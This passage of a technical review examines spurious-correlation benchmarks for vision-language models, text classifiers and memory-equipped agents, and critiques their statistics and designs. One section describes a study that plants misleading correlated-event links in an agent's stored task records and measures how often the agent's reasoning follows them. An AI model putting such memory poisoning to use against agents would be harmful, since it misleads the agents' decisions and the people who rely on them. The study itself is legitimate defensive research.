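4. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate on the pictures with the cue. This left 124 cases.

In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella could lead a model to answer that it is raining. Each case in the benchmark has the original image and ten generated images that contain the cue.

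The second step is weaker than it sounds because the prompt to GPT-4o described the error as "most likely due to spurious correlation", so the human reviewers did most of the real filtering.

The fourth step is a proper check, but it is noisy because 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If the cue had no effect and each of the three models independently got half the pictures right, about a third of the cases would still pass. The actual pass rate was 64%, so many of the cues are probably real, but some cases may have passed by chance.

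The table shows six of the 15 models tested. The last column is for questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original images | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
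| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original images. For GPT-4o this follows from the design, since it had already got all those questions wrong. The other models' scores show that they share many of its errors. However, the gap between the first and last columns overstates the effect of the cues, because the original images were already hard. Other questions that GPT-4o had got wrong would make a better comparison.

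The best score on the original images is 37.9% in Yang and colleagues' preprint and 35.0% in the published version. Llama-3.2-11B was one of the two best models in the preprint, but it scored 25.3% in the published version. The benchmark has only 124 questions, so the standard error is about four points, which is too large to rank models with similar scores.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe the current state of the technology. Some newer models have scores on a related test, MM-SpuBench, in which a model picks the feature that best identifies an object from one essential feature and three spurious ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports 73.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 60.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, both small open models. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could recognise an object by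 the right feature and still name the wrong feature.

### Learning from generated bias

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on some of the cases and tested them on others, so the cues in the test were new. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Fine-tuned on | Original images, new cues | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images | 45.6% | 81.4% |
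| Generated pictures with the cue | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

They suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue. It may instead have learned to reject its first choice, because the tempting answer was wrong in these fine-tuning examples. The 14-point loss on ordinary questions fits this second explanation.

Rejecting every first choice can't be the full explanation, though. The model started with 35.2% of the answers right, so that strategy would score at most 64.8% on the original images and 18.8% on ordinary questions. The model must have learned something more selective, even if it was only to choose the most prominent object in a picture less often.

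I think this is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something useful about real images from artificial bias, but the comparison has two weaknesses. There were about 870 generated images for fine-tuning and only about 87 original ones, so some of the advantage probably comes from having more data. The training and test cases also went through the same selection process. A harder test would use natural cues found in another way, such as those in the *SpurLens* photographs.

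### Model size and multiple cues

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models zero-shot on CelebA and on UrbanCars, which has two injected cues. The table shows rank correlations between properties of the models and their scores:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
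| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

They attribute the decline in the first row to the number of cues. UrbanCars also differs from CelebA in having pasted images, but a comparison within UrbanCars, where all the images are pasted, supports their explanation. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car and 0.16 when both were misleading.

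The claim that size is irrelevant is less well supported. With a different set of prompts, the correlation on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is statistically significant for 194 models. Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a 25-point difference between two training sets of similar size to data curation alone. But the models trained on those two sets were of different kinds, and another curated set of about the same size did only nine points better than the uncurated one.

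### Predicting which cue a text classifier will follow

Researchers have also injected correlations into text to find out which of two cues a language model relies on. In one example, every training passage in one class is code with Spanish text and every passage in the other is English prose, so either language or the presence of code separates the classes perfectly. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, where the two cues disagree, and it mostly classified by language.

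The experiments covered 37 features, including tone, capital letters, lying and harmful advice. These gave 663 usable pairs, each tested with the correlation in both directions. A language model wrote most of the passages to order, and another checked them. The researchers then gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating, so that

margin of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

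The margin is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows A when the two disagree. The researchers left out a pair, calculated the strengths from the other pairs, and used them to predict the winner of the pair they had left out. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and for 96.5% when they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

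Colored MNIST showed that models favor easier cues, and this result extends that finding to many cues of similar strength. Language and altered spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn another feature that correlated with lying in its training data. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped a fine-tuned model but hardly affected a probe.

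The relative strength of two features doesn't always determine which one a model learns. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy.

The setup is artificial mainly because the correlation is perfect, so, as in Waterbirds-100, nothing in the training data shows which feature is the target. When the researchers added counterexamples, the effect depended on how many there were, not on their share of the data. If this holds for images, describing a benchmark as "95% biased" leaves out the more important figure, the number of counterexamples. These results are preliminary. AI agents ran most of the experiments, and the researcher who wrote them up expects at least one conclusion to be wrong but is about 80% confident in the overall picture.

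### Planting links in an agent's memory

An AI agent may keep records of past tasks and retrieve them when it faces a new one. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests whether misleading patterns in those records affect its decisions. The researchers searched datasets of household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping for pairs of events that were correlated without one causing the other. They found 21,972 such pairs and planted them in the records, leaving the tasks unchanged.

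There are three types of pairs. In the first, the records contain a common cause of both events. In the second, the common cause is missing from the records. In the third, the link appears only because the memory over-represents certain records, such as those of short tasks.

These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks with four memory systems. The last three columns show how often the model's reasoning followed a planted link.

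| Memory system | Accuracy on the original tasks | Recorded common cause | Hidden common cause | Selection of records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory improved accuracy on the original tasks and made the agent much more likely to follow a planted link. The second result partly follows from the experiment's design, because an agent without memory can't read the planted records. Comparing each memory system before and after planting would isolate the effect of the planted records.

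The questions are also artificial. In one example, agents that visited the fridge first usually succeeded, because both events were common in tasks that involved cooling something. The correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.03 when the researchers held the type of task constant. They then ask the model whether a task will succeed, given that the agent went to the fridge first, and count "yes" as a spurious answer. But "yes" may be a reasonable forecast if the new task also involves cooling something. The question also explicitly mentions the cue, which an ordinary task wouldn't do.

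An agent with memory can store the result of a bad decision and retrieve it later. Image benchmarks lack this danger because a classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. In these tests, accuracy often fell over the steps after a misleading retrieval, though it sometimes partly recovered.

### What carries over from small image benchmarks

Group DRO still works on a pretrained model when researchers fine-tune it on data with known groups. In the CLIP tests on Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 54.4% with ERM to 73.7%, but lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 83.3%. The method is limited to fine-tuning because nobody has group labels for all the correlations in web-scale pretraining data.

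Rankings of methods also seem to be unreliable for large pretrained models. *The Trap of Trajectory* includes an adaptation of JTT. With Llama 4 and G-Memory, this adaptation reduced reliance on all three types of planted link in household tasks (for example, from 57.6% to 41.7% for hidden common causes) but increased reliance on all three in online shopping.

Mitigation methods that helped small networks under severe bias often made them worse when the bias was mild, but none of these experiments varies the strength of a correlation during pretraining to see whether the same happens in large models. Nor do they test whether the method that works best on Waterbirds also works best on the natural cues that a multimodal model relies on. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning one such model on Waterbirds with several methods, then comparing how the resulting models perform on ordinary photographs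 with and without the usual cues.
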